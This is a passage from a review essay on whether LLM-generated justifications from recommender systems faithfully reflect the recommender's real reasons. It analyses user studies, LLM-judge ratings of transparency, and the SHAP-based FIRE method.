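Suppose a shop tells a customer that it recommended a camping stove because she bought a tent. She has an answer to why she saw the stove, but she can't tell whether the shop matched product categories or looked at what other tent buyers bought. A help page could explain that the system compares customers' purchases without telling her which purchase led to the stove. A text can also explain neither why she saw the stove nor how the system works, and only give her reasons to like the stove.

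In *Large Language Models as Conversational Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2024), 160 active users of a film website compared its usual recommender with a chatbot running on Llama 2. Users said which of the two gave more explainable recommendations, but the survey did not mention transparency. The chatbot did better, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three scenarios, in which people wanted something niche.

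One participant praised the chatbot for explaining why they might like the films. Another called it a "black box" and wanted to know which algorithm produced the recommendations, giving SVD, a form of matrix factorisation, as an example.

Wardatzky and colleagues had 216 participants rate film justifications written by a language model. When the prompt told the model to make the recommender more transparent, participants rated the texts higher for transparency, but their ratings for understanding why they saw the film did not change significantly. This is some evidence that people answer the two questions differently, but the researchers report no direct test of whether the instruction affected one rating more than the other. The model had no information about the recommender in these cases, so the higher ratings can't have come from a better account of how the recommender worked.

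### What an average rating hides

About 17 people rated each text in that study, and they disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.11 over all the questions, depending on the kind of text. A difference between two averages can still be real, but it poorly predicts how any one user will react.

Some of this disagreement comes from people using the rating scale differently. Suppose a strict participant gives a template 2 and a language model's text 3, while a generous one gives them 4 and 5. Both rate the language model's text one point higher. But if each participant saw only one text, and the strict one got the language model's, it would score 3 and the template would score 4, so the template would look better.

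A within-participants design avoids this problem by having everyone rate both kinds of text. But participants notice the contrast, so a template that seems adequate on its own may seem bare beside a longer text. Users of a streaming service would normally see only one of them. A between-participants design gives each group one kind of text, which is closer to normal use but needs many more people for differences between strict and generous raters to even out. Wardatzky and colleagues chose this design for comparing prompts because a participant's reaction to one kind of text could affect her ratings of the next.

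### Testing what users have learned

A rating records how well a user thinks she understands the system. Researchers could test her actual understanding by asking her to predict what the system will do, such as which of two films it will recommend next or what will happen if she deletes a film from her history.

The language model in Oshchepkov and Tommasel's popularity recommender connected each recommended hit to the user's favourite artists. A user who believed these texts might expect the system to recommend a little-known album by one of those artists. The system would recommend another hit instead, so her prediction would be wrong even if she had given the texts the highest rating for transparency.

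The test score would have to allow for guessing. If a participant chooses correctly in 14 of 20 pairs, and guessing would give 10, her score is:

(14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4

A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no better than guessing. The researchers would also need a comparison group that saw the same recommendations without justifications, because people can notice patterns in the recommendations themselves. If that group got 13 pairs right on average and the group that read the justifications got 14, the readers would have learned little from them.

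Wardatzky and colleagues cite an argument from health research, by Hulstijn and colleagues, that evaluations should use both objective and subjective measures. In the Wardatzky and Feng studies, participants gave opinions about the texts and did not have to predict anything. The results show how transparent the texts seemed, but not whether people learned how the recommender worked.

### Early comparisons with templates

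The first user studies compared template justifications with ones written by language models that are now several generations old. In a 2024 study by Lubos and colleagues, 97 people each compared a template with a text by Llama 2. They were in three groups, one for each kind of recommender.

According to Sasai, all three groups rated how satisfied they were, how understandable the text was, and how well it helped them evaluate the film. Each group also answered questions specific to that group.

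| Group | Reason given in the template | Ratings collected only in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | The film has genres the user likes | Transparency, trust in the system |
| Item-based | Users with similar preferences rated the film highly | Efficiency |
| Knowledge-based | The film has the genre, director and actor the user asked for | Persuasiveness, satisfaction with the film |

If this summary is right, the study provides no transparency ratings for collaborative filtering, which would have been the most informative case. The item-based template for *The Shawshank Redemption* described the method by mentioning other users' ratings. Comparing its transparency rating with that of the language model's text would have shown whether people noticed when a text described the method less clearly. The understandability ratings can't show this, because they measure how easily people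 could follow the text, and a reader can follow a film description without knowing how the system chose the film.

In *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models*, participants clearly preferred the language model's texts and rated them higher on almost every measure. The paper also reports that the texts were sometimes unclear when the reasons were more complex, as in the knowledge-based group. If the groups were equally large, only about 32 people rated transparency, all for a recommender whose real reasons were easy to put into words.

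The language model's texts were also longer. For *Legends of the Fall*, the template has 34 words and the language model's version has 68. Participants who preferred one text over the other also rated its characteristics, giving high marks for creativity and detail but a low one for length.

Even so, extra length may have helped the other ratings. Wardatzky and colleagues found that longer texts received higher ratings across their questions, with a correlation of 0.46, and that texts that were harder to read also scored higher. These are only correlations, and the longer texts differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that part of a language model's advantage over a template could come from the amount of detail.

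The pilot study by Albert and colleagues measured transparency and the other six goals on Tintarev and Masthoff's list. The 25 participants were AI researchers at a workshop. Each chose the closest match to their own tastes from a set of viewing profiles, so the recommendations were for a made-up viewer.

The recommender was Personalized PageRank, which follows random links through a knowledge graph, keeps returning to films in the profile, and gives high ranks to the films it reaches often. Participants compared three kinds of text: a template that reported a path through the graph, a language model's rewording of that template, and a text a language model wrote from a larger part of the graph.

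In one example, the template's justification for recommending *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 1* was that it came from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. This is true but an unconvincing reason to watch the film. The larger part of the graph also included the fact that *Mockingjay* is the sequel to *Catching Fire*, so a language model could find a much more natural connection, though not necessarily the one that led to the recommendation.

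The texts written from the larger part of the graph did best on the seven goals. Participants said they liked these texts mainly because they were more detailed and more pleasant to read, which doesn't show that the texts revealed more about the recommender. The ratings varied so much between participants that Albert and colleagues draw no firm conclusions. AI researchers also know more than most people about how recommenders work, so ordinary users might rate the texts differently.

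### When researchers measure something else

Researchers who study language models' justifications don't always ask about transparency. Zhou and Joachims (2023), for example, had 120 people compare film reviews by a language model with reviews by humans, and asked how accurate, informative, persuasive and interesting the reviews were.

Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2023) also left transparency out of *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*. GPT-3.5 chose two films for each of the 94 participants based on their likes and dislikes, and two more were picked at random from a list of 594 popular films. Some explanations referred to the participant's tastes, while others were generic. Silva's faithfulness tests later used the film preferences collected in this study.

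Participants rated each text on a five-point scale for how well it helped them judge whether they would like the film, how well it fitted their tastes, and how convincing it was. For films GPT-3.5 had chosen, they did not rate the texts that referred to their tastes as significantly more personal than the generic ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that even the generic texts may have highlighted features participants liked, because the films themselves matched their tastes.

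With generic texts, participants found the justifications for random films about 0.8 points less personal than those for GPT-3.5's choices. Adding references to participants' tastes narrowed that gap by about 0.5 points. These references therefore made the most difference when the user's tastes had played no part in the choice of film. Silva and colleagues did not ask whether the texts made people think they understood the recommender, so these ratings can't be used as a measure of transparency.

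Their participants' ratings were also closely related. Persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of how helpful people found a text for judging a film, ahead of personalisation and expected enjoyment. People who find a text convincing may therefore rate it highly on other qualities, much as Balog and Radlinski's participants did.

### Mentioning films the user has watched

Later studies asked about transparency in larger samples. Manderlier and colleagues had 326 people rate transparency and four other qualities. Feng and colleagues asked about it in an experiment with 759 people in the United States. They published in 2026, but most of their texts came from GPT-4 Turbo, which has a knowledge cutoff of April 2023.

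Participants first marked the films they had seen from a list of popular titles. GPT-4 Turbo had recommended films in advance for the possible viewing histories, and participants rated recommendations for films they had not yet seen. One group got no explanation, another got a generic text about the film, and a third got a "contextualised" text that linked the film to ones they had watched.

For *Ready Player One*, the generic text compared the film to a blend of *Willy Wonka*, *Tron* and a Rubik's Cube. The contextualised text compared the film's competition to *The Hunger Games* and its virtual world to *Jumanji*, both of which were in the user's viewing history. All three groups received recommendations from the same procedure, so the main difference between them was the text.

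Participants answered on a seven-point scale. Feng and colleagues combined most of the ratings into broader scores, including one that averages transparency, trust and scrutability. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect of a contextualised text compared with no explanation, from a regression that accounts for differences between participants.

| Ratings combined | No explanation | Generic text | Contextualised text | Estimated effect |
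|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust, scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | +0.42 |
| Persuasiveness, satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Effectiveness, efficiency, helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | +0.28 |

The gain in the score that includes transparency is the best supported. Simple comparisons between the groups also found significant gains on the other scores, but they appear to have treated all 2,740 ratings as independent, even though each person gave several. The regression accounts for this, and in it the gains in the second and third rows were not significant. Feng and colleagues mention transparency among the qualities that improved, but they tested only the combined score for significance. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of an improvement in the three qualities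 combined, but weaker evidence for transparency alone.

The group without explanations gave an average of 4.94, well above the midpoint of 4, although the transparency statement is about whether "the text" reveals the basis of the recommendations. These participants may have been rating some other text, such as a plot summary, or their general impression of the film. A score of 5 in such a study therefore doesn't mean that people learned much about the recommender. The generic texts added almost nothing to the 4.94 average, so fluent writing about a film was not enough to raise it.

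Some of the gain from contextualised texts may have been warranted, because GPT-4 Turbo had used the viewing history to choose the films, and mentioning that history told people something true about the basis of the recommendation. The specific comparisons are less certain to reflect that basis, because the model wrote them in response to a separate prompt that asked it to show how the film appealed to someone with that history. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning about a real input from the effect of seeing familiar titles.

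The recommender also had data only on which films people had watched, so a justification could cite a film that someone had hated as evidence of her tastes. Feng and colleagues warn that users may lose trust if a system attributes to them preferences they don't have.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed 30 people, whose answers help explain the ratings. A 29-year-old woman said she trusted the texts because they mentioned other films and were right about the characters. She could check those facts from memory, but the texts gave her no way to check how the recommender had used the films. A 32-year-old man felt he understood that the recommended films weren't for him. His comment shows that he understood the films, which is closer to effectiveness, though the researchers present it as a sign of better control and transparency.

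Many interviewees judged the film along with the text, although the questionnaire asked about the text. People who already considered recommenders useful gave higher ratings whichever text they saw. Each additional film in the viewing history raised the combined score by only about 0.05 points, and some users found the longer lists of comparisons redundant.

A smaller experiment with 140 people and texts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results, including for transparency, though some of the differences were not significant. The pattern is therefore not limited to GPT-4 Turbo, but both models are old.

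### Changing the tone

If a transparency rating measured only how much people learn about the system, changing the tone of an explanation but not its content should not affect the rating. Okoso and colleagues tested the effects of tone in *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2024). They used a language model to invent films, hotels and household products, describe them, and rewrite each description in six tones, such as formal and humorous. Participants compared the versions in pairs.

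Tone significantly affected almost everything participants rated, including transparency. The items were fictitious and the texts only described them, so no version could have given the real reason for a recommendation, even if the language model added or dropped some details when it changed the tone. The effects also depended on the type of item and on participants' age and personality, so no single tone is likely to seem most transparent to everyone.

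In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), Okoso and colleagues tested how an explanation's tone affects decisions, rather than ratings, in film recommendations, advice on forming an opinion, and predictions of whether an offender would commit another crime. The effect of tone differed between these uses, and older people were more easily influenced. Some participants thought a suitable tone made the explanations clearer, while others worried that someone could use tone to manipulate them. Very extroverted participants' opinions of the system did not always match the decisions they made with it.

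## Whether users rate faithful justifications as more transparent

If users could tell when a justification gives the recommender's real reasons, their transparency ratings would be an easy way to test faithfulness. Four studies come close to checking whether they can. None found that people reliably rate faithful justifications as more transparent, though each study changed several things at once.

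### What a clean test needs

A clean test would compare justifications that differ only in faithfulness. The collaborative filter, for example, suggested *Ronin* mainly because the user had watched *Titanic*, which contributed 58 per cent of *Ronin*'s score, while *Heat* contributed 7 per cent. A researcher could show one group "We recommend *Ronin* because you watched *Titanic*" and another group the same sentence with *Heat* in place of *Titanic*. The sentences have the same length and tone, and both mention a film the user has watched, but only the first gives the main reason.

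They still differ in plausibility. *Heat* and *Ronin* are both crime thrillers with Robert De Niro, so many people would find the unfaithful sentence more convincing. The researcher would therefore need other recommendations in which the faithful reason is also the more plausible one, and would compare like with like:

effect of faithfulness = average rating of faithful texts − average rating of equally plausible unfaithful texts

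Participants should rate recommendations made for them, since a stranger can't tell whether a justification describes their tastes correctly. They should also rate transparency and perceived understanding separately.

### Texts written without the recommender's reasons

Wardatzky and colleagues deliberately included texts that could be faithful only by chance. Their recommender, PGPR, finds films by following paths through a knowledge graph, and the language model gpt-oss 120b wrote the justifications. They divided 216 participants into five groups, and each group read texts generated with a different prompt. Each participant rated eight texts on six statements about transparency, perceived understanding, satisfaction, scrutability, persuasiveness and the quality of the recommendation. The table shows the average of all six ratings on a five-point scale and the average from 14 LLM judges.

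| What the prompt contained besides the recommended film | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a lay reader, transparency as the goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Description of a lay reader, viewing history, transparency as the goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Description of a lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| PGPR's path (the baseline) | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The baseline texts are the closest to faithful, because the model had the path that PGPR returned. The prompt behind the top-rated texts left out both the path and the viewer's tastes. It described the reader as an occasional film viewer who doesn't know how recommenders work, and gave the goal of making the system more transparent. The model therefore invented the viewer's tastes, but participants rated these texts half a point higher than the baseline.

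Only one of the six ratings concerns transparency, and Wardatzky and colleagues do not report its average for each prompt. They report that transparency ratings differed significantly between the five groups. They describe the baseline as consistently the lowest, so it probably came last on transparency too.

Users rated texts as significantly more transparent when the prompt named transparency as the goal (p = 0.015), with an effect size of 0.30. If that figure is a rank-biserial correlation, a common choice for the study's test, a text written with the goal would outscore one written without it about 65 per cent of the time. But the prompts differed in other ways, and the texts without the goal seem to include the short baseline texts, which would exaggerate the effect. Only the second and third prompts in the table differ in the goal alone, and their overall averages are 0.08 points apart.

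The first two prompts differ only in that one supplied films the viewer had really watched, while the other left the model to invent her tastes. Participants rated the texts with real films 3.57 and those with invented tastes 3.63, so accurate information about the viewer did not raise the ratings. Participants may have been unable to tell which details were accurate, because the texts were written for other people. A woman who avoids horror films would notice if a service told her that she loved them. Wardatzky and colleagues agree that people might spot invented details more easily in their own recommendations.

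Length could also explain the baseline's low ratings. Its texts averaged 28 words in a single sentence, the shortest of any prompt. The correlation between length and ratings was 0.46, but the baseline could account for almost all of it. If its 20 texts were both the shortest and the lowest rated of the 100 in the user study, and length made no difference among the other 80, the correlation would still be 0.48. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people disliked short texts or disliked bare path-based reasons that happened to be short.

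User ratings of longer texts about the path would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers generated such texts, using prompts that described how PGPR works and included both the path and the viewing history, but only the LLM judges rated them. The language model ignored the history in these prompts and wrote about the path. On average, the judges rated these texts about 0.25 points above the baseline, and the other four kinds of text in the table roughly 0.9 points above it. Length therefore does not seem to fully explain the LLM judges' higher ratings for those four kinds.

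### How well LLM judges predict people's ratings

With LLM judges, researchers can compare far more texts than people could read. Wardatzky and colleagues collected about 8.9 million ratings from their 14 models. They could then check the models against the human participants, which matters for any study that uses only LLM judges.

Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings matched people's most closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 and a Kendall's tau of 0.41. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.41 means that Grok and the human raters agreed on the order of about 70 per cent of pairs. Participants agreed with one another much less, with an average tau between 0.08 and 0.24 depending on the prompt. If Grok was compared with average human ratings, much of the disagreement between individuals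 would have cancelled out, so its higher tau probably doesn't mean that it understands people better than people do.

Larger models generally matched people better, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using models with at least 120 billion parameters as judges. When the researchers repeated each request five times with a little randomness, three models gave the same rating every time in more than 70 per cent of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half.

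The LLM judges' average rating was within 0.1 points of the human average for four of the five kinds of text in the user study, but half a point too low for the baseline, whose short texts report the recommender's own reasons. A study that relies on LLM judges may therefore exaggerate how much people dislike such texts.

The judges also distinguished less clearly than people did between the qualities they rated. Naming transparency as the goal raised their ratings for both transparency and perceived understanding, while people's ratings for understanding didn't change significantly. The judges' ratings of the films also varied with the accompanying text. For the same recommendations, Claude Haiku 4.5's average quality rating ranged from 1.74 to 2.55 depending on the prompt used to generate the text, and DeepSeek V3.1's ranged from 1.33 to 3.11.

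These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may predict people's ratings more accurately, but they still could not judge faithfulness under the same conditions. Each judge saw three films from the user's history, the recommended film and the justification, but no information about how PGPR had chosen the film. Human raters lacked this information too, so even a model that imitated them perfectly could not judge faithfulness.

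### A popularity ranking that looks personal

Oshchepkov and Tommasel used one LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which was not one of those 14. For each recommender, they compared a template with texts generated from four prompts. The minimal prompt named the item and described the recommendation method in one sentence. The context-rich prompt added the user's profile, favourite artists or genres, and recent choices. The other two prompts contained the same information as the context-rich one plus an instruction, either to analyse the user's tastes before writing or to write as a critic.

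The judge rated each text's transparency, meaning how well it conveyed the underlying reasoning. It also rated "accuracy", which Oshchepkov and Tommasel define as consistency with the user's known preferences. The table gives both scores, on a five-point scale, for music from the service Last.fm. Each score is an average over five recommendations for each of 50 users.

| Text | Popularity: transparency | Popularity: accuracy | Neighbours: transparency | Neighbours: accuracy |
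|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.01 | 2.76 | 3.92 | 5.00 |
| Minimal prompt | 1.96 | 2.59 | 3.80 | 4.89 |
| Context-rich prompt | 3.52 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| Analysis of tastes first | 3.71 | 4.75 | 3.95 | 4.81 |
| Written as a critic | 3.40 | 4.62 | 3.74 | 4.60 |

Users rated the context-rich texts for the popularity recommender 2.5 points higher for transparency than the template, which gave the real reason. For the nearest-neighbour recommender, they rated the context-rich texts slightly lower than the template (3.73 versus 3.92). The results for films were similar. The score rose from 1.92 to 3.51 for the popularity recommender and almost didn't change for the nearest-neighbour recommender (3.76 and 3.75).

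A template and a language model's text differ in style and length as well as in the reasons they give. The minimal and context-rich prompts allow a fairer comparison, because a language model wrote both texts and both prompts described the method. Only the context-rich prompt included the user's details, which the popularity recommender had not used. Adding those details raised the transparency score from 1.96 to 3.52, so the judge scored justifications higher when they gave reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

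The context-rich texts also obscured a real difference between the recommenders. With templates, the neighbour method scored 2.9 points higher for transparency than the popularity ranking, and this gap reflected a real difference, since only the neighbour method used the listener's history. With context-rich texts, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. A listener who read only those texts would be unlikely to learn that the popularity ranking recommended the same hits to everyone.

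A bias towards GPT-4.1-mini's own style can't fully explain these scores, because texts by Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also scored higher than the templates when the prompt included the user's details. But the size of the gap may be misleading. Wardatzky's judges rated short, path-based texts lower than people did, and human listeners might likewise rate a plain statement about popularity higher than 1.01. Oshchepkov and Tommasel also note earlier evidence that LLM judges are less reliable on transparency than on other qualities.

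This judge seems not to have rated four separate qualities. Its average scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction differed by at most 0.03 points in every combination of dataset, recommender and text. For music, they were identical to two decimal places in 14 of 15 combinations. Transparency scores did move separately, since the instruction to write as a critic raised persuasiveness and slightly lowered transparency.

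### Why the "accuracy" score favours unfaithful texts

This accuracy score compares the justification with the user's tastes, not with how the recommender chose the item. Suppose a service suggests its most-played track to someone who mostly listens to heavy metal. A justification that cites the track's popularity is faithful, but it gives the judge nothing to match against her profile. A justification that says she will like the track's loud guitars because she loves metal matches her profile well, so it should score higher, even though her love of metal played no part in the recommendation.

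For the popularity recommender, the faithful template scored 2.76 for accuracy and the context-rich text scored 4.59. Any text that presents the user's tastes as the reason for a popularity-based recommendation is unfaithful, so in this case the score rises with the material that makes a text misleading. For a recommender that really matched genres or artists, consistency with the user's tastes would be a better guide to faithfulness.

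The high score for analysing the user's tastes first has the same weakness. Oshchepkov and Tommasel suggest that showing the intermediate reasoning helps people understand the logic of a recommendation. But the prompt asked the language model to reason about the user's preferences, and the popularity ranking had no such step. The judge also saw only the final text, not the analysis before it.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that designers could choose a recommender for its recommendations, even if it is simple or opaque, and add a language model to supply good explanations. But they warn that such explanations could persuade people with reasons that don't reflect the recommendation. The popularity results also cast doubt on this approach, because they suggest that high scores don't mean users have learned how the system works.

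### Two kinds of text from one recommender

Manderlier and colleagues had people rate films recommended to them personally, which avoids the main weakness of Wardatzky's study. They used the matrix factorisation recommender built from user types. The 326 participants were students and staff at a French-speaking university in Belgium, and each rated three recommendations. About a quarter saw no explanation. The rest read model-based texts, history-based texts or texts that combined both kinds of information.

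The questionnaire had a separate statement for each meaning of transparency, one about understanding why the system recommended this film and the other about understanding broadly how the system works. The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. They then compared the groups in pairs with Dunn's test. The table gives the p-values, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

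| Comparison | Why this film | How the system works |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of text | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Model-based and history-based | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Model-based and combined | 1 | 0.104 |
| History-based and combined | 0.276 | 1 |

The history-based texts got higher ratings than the model-based ones on both statements. Manderlier and colleagues find this somewhat counterintuitive because they consider the model-based texts faithful and the history-based ones unfaithful. They suggest that people found texts that mentioned familiar films more relatable.

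The differences were small. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta, which compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other:

delta = share of pairs where A is higher − share of pairs where B is higher

If users rated the history-based text higher in 40 per cent of such pairs, lower in 28 per cent and the same in the rest, delta would be 0.12, which researchers usually call negligible. All the statistically significant differences in the study were negligible or small.

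The two transparency results might also be due to chance. The study tested seven statements about the explanations, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Three ratings from the same person are also not independent, though Manderlier and colleagues treat their observations as independent because they assigned participants to groups at random. If the tests counted those ratings separately, the true p-values are higher.

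The larger problem is that this experiment compared two sources of information more than it compared faithful and unfaithful texts. The model-based prompt banned any mention of the mechanism, so its texts only praised the film's themes and style. Participants complained in their comments that these texts were vague and could apply to any film or user. The history-based texts at least mentioned films the user had rated highly, and those ratings were real inputs to the recommender. The higher transparency ratings for the history-based texts may therefore have been partly deserved.

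The justifications differed in length here too, despite the two-sentence limit. In the paper's three examples of each kind, translated from French, the history-based justifications average 43 words and the model-based ones 26.

The median rating was 4 out of 5 for every kind of text on every statement, including the one about how the system works. Users therefore agreed in at least half of their ratings that the text gave them a broad understanding of the system, although the prompts excluded the mechanism from every text. A reader of the history-based texts would most likely conclude that the system looks for films with similar stories or moods, when it actually used only film ratings.

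### Restaurant texts of equal length

*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a clean test of this question. Its recommender shows which similar restaurants, and which of their attributes, had the most weight in a recommendation. GPT-4o then wrote a justification from those attributes.

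For comparison, the researchers trained a separate model to predict ratings and used SHAP to find the attributes that mattered most to that model. GPT-4o wrote a second text from these attributes. Its reasons were as specific as the first text's, but they came from a model that had not made the recommendation. Two more texts gave only general reasons, either that the restaurant resembled others the user had liked or that friends with similar tastes favoured it. All four texts were 60 to 68 words long.

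The 1,363 participants answered questions about their closest friend's tastes, then rated a recommendation on that friend's behalf. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale. The first statement is about whether the text helps the friend understand what the recommendation is based on, and the second is about whether the friend has gained insight into why the restaurant was recommended.

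| Text | Basis of the recommendation (transparency) | Why this restaurant (understanding) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 3.27 |
| Similar restaurants | 4.89 | 4.91 |
| Friends' tastes | 5.03 | 5.12 |
| Attributes from the separate model | 5.64 | 5.45 |
| Attributes from the recommender | 5.83 | 5.71 |

Users rated the faithful text highest on both statements. Its lead over the text from the separate model was significant for understanding (p < 0.05) but not for transparency (p = 0.097). The transparency ratings are compatible with anything from no difference to an advantage of about 0.4 points.

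These small leads may have little to do with faithfulness. Before the recommendation, participants read that their friend had liked two restaurants with chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere. In the example that Leng and colleagues print in full, the faithful text mentions exactly those features, while the other specific text mentions free WiFi and family-friendly options, which had not come up. Participants could see that the faithful text matched what they had just read without knowing anything about the recommender. They also rated the same restaurant as a better fit for the friend when it came with the faithful text (5.82 against 4.83).

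The faithful texts had another advantage. The system generated several drafts, had LLM judges score them for transparency, trust and four other qualities, and used the scores to choose one. The other texts were not selected this way, but participants still did not rate the faithful texts significantly higher for transparency.

A true difference of this size would have been easy to miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.19 points, given how much the ratings varied, a study would need about

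2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.58 ÷ 0.19² ≈ 690 people per group

where 1.58 is the average variance of the two groups' ratings. Leng and colleagues had 252 and 233. They also call for experiments that present the same content in different phrasings, and the same phrasing with content from different sources, which would remove several of these confounds.

### Why faithful texts might not score higher

The simplest explanation is that users can't detect unfaithfulness. The text doesn't show whether the recommender used the reason it gives, so users can judge only how plausible that reason is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar when people judged answers from an AI system. Participants rated explanations that a model had written independently of the answer as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it. They rated the system's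 own reasoning traces as helpful in 56.5 per cent of responses, the lowest share. Such traces are supposed to record how the system reached its answer, though they may not be faithful either.

This explanation predicts that faithful and unfaithful texts will get the same ratings if they are otherwise alike. It can't explain by itself why the unfaithful ones sometimes got higher ratings, so something else in those texts must have raised them.

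Users may rate justifications as more transparent when they are more detailed. In the restaurant experiment, specific reasons from the wrong model scored at least 0.6 points higher for transparency than general reasons of about the same length, while switching to the right model added only 0.2. Extra information can mislead people even when it is true. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that people gave a discriminatory model more support than it deserved when its explanation included components that were correct but didn't help them judge whether the model was accurate or fair. But Manderlier and colleagues found that texts combining two sources of information were not rated as significantly more transparent than either simpler kind, and people were less satisfied with them. Some participants could not follow the connections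 between films in those texts.

Users might instead be rating what they learn about the item. Someone who reads that a film is a tense thriller with a twist may rate the system as more transparent for telling them so. This would fit the experiments on tone, where transparency ratings changed although the texts only described items. But in the study by Feng and colleagues, generic film texts scored almost the same as no explanation on the measure that includes transparency. In Manderlier's study, users rated texts that mostly described the film as less transparent than those that mentioned the user's own films.

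A specific link between the item and something the reader recognises about the user seems to matter most. The texts that did well in Feng's and Manderlier's studies mentioned films the user had watched, and the best restaurant text repeated tastes that participants had just read about. GPT-4.1-mini's scores rose when the texts could draw on the listener's profile. The top-rated texts in Wardatzky's study also fit this pattern, because the language model made up a personal link when it had no real one. Such a link looks like a reason for the recommendation, whether or not the recommender used it.

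Researchers could separate these explanations by first telling half the participants how the recommender works. Participants who know that a service ranks tracks purely by popularity can reject a justification that cites their love of metal. If they rated that justification as less transparent than the uninformed participants did, the uninformed participants' higher ratings would be due to missing information. If the informed participants' ratings stayed high, people would be responding to the detail or the personal link even when they could see that the justification didn't give the real reason.

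## Ways to tie the text to the recommender's reasons

Users don't reliably notice unfaithful justifications, so the service has to prevent or catch them. Its designers can control what goes into the language model's prompt or check the text afterwards. They can also let users inspect and correct the information behind a recommendation.

### Measuring what moved the prediction

Sani and colleagues designed FIRE as an alternative to imitating customer reviews. It finds which features most influenced the recommender's prediction and gives only those to the language model. It measures their influence with SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for a model's inputs.

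Suppose a recommender gives a typical guest a 50 per cent chance of liking a typical hotel. One guest often mentions gyms in her reviews, and one hotel has good reviews for its gym but poor ones for quietness. SHAP can replace any of these facts with a typical value in the recommender's input. The table shows the predicted chance that she will like the hotel.

| Facts about gyms | Quietness reviews hidden | Quietness reviews included |
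|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 40% |
| Guest's interest only | 50% | 40% |
| Hotel's gym reviews only | 56% | 46% |
| Both | 80% | 70% |

SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. The guest's interest in gyms adds 24 points if the recommender already has the gym's reviews, and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the SHAP value is 12. The gym's reviews add 30 points if the guest's interest has already been added and 6 if it hasn't, for an average of 18. The quietness reviews always subtract 10. Adding all three values to the initial 50 gives the prediction of 70.

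### How FIRE turns SHAP values into text

FIRE needs features that people can read, so GPT-4.1-mini first extracts from the reviews what each customer wanted and what the item offered. FIRE groups similar phrases and records how often each group occurs in a user's or item's reviews, along with the ratings in those reviews. A model made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the user will like the item, dislike it or be neutral. GPT-4.1-mini then writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words based on at most five of the most influential features.

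Sani and colleagues tested FIRE on about two million reviews of hotels on TripAdvisor, films and television on Amazon, and restaurants on Yelp. They compared it with six generators trained on reviews: PETER, two versions of PEPLER, PRAG, ERRA and CIER. PRAG, which retrieves past reviews before it writes, was the strongest competitor. The table shows each system's accuracy in predicting opinions (an F1 score from 0 to 1), then the share of its texts that mentioned the same need or item feature as the user's own review.

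| Measure | System | TripAdvisor | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | FIRE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Prediction | Best competitor | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Same user need | FIRE | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Same user need | PRAG | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Same item feature | FIRE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Same item feature | PRAG | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

FIRE predicted opinions roughly as well as the other systems, so it lost little accuracy by using readable features. The other scores don't measure faithfulness, because they compare the text with a review, a standard that Sani and colleagues criticise. FIRE's evaluation did not include a deletion test on the features in the text.

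FIRE should prevent the common error of citing features that played no part in the prediction. Its justifications can still misstate a feature's effect, because FIRE selects features by the size of their SHAP values and ignores the sign. In the hotel example, it could select the quietness reviews even though they lowered the prediction. Sani and colleagues say the prompt contains the features' names, the predicted opinion and the required structure, but they don't mention the direction of each feature's influence. A language model given "room quietness" and a positive prediction might praise the quiet rooms.

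The prompt also includes an instruction to connect a user's need with an item's feature, but SHAP values don't show which features worked together. The values for the two gym facts would still be 12 and 18 if each had raised the prediction independently. In one of FIRE's failures, the justification linked a guest's wish for convenient dining to a hotel's attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms. If all the most influential features describe the user, the text may give no reason to choose that particular hotel.

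A service that wants to use FIRE has to adopt a recommender with readable inputs and pay for a language model to process its reviews. Whether users would accept the justifications is unknown, because nobody rated them as a user of the recommender. Eighteen people did rate how well GPT-4.1-mini performed tasks such as extracting features, with averages between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

### Limiting what the prompt contains

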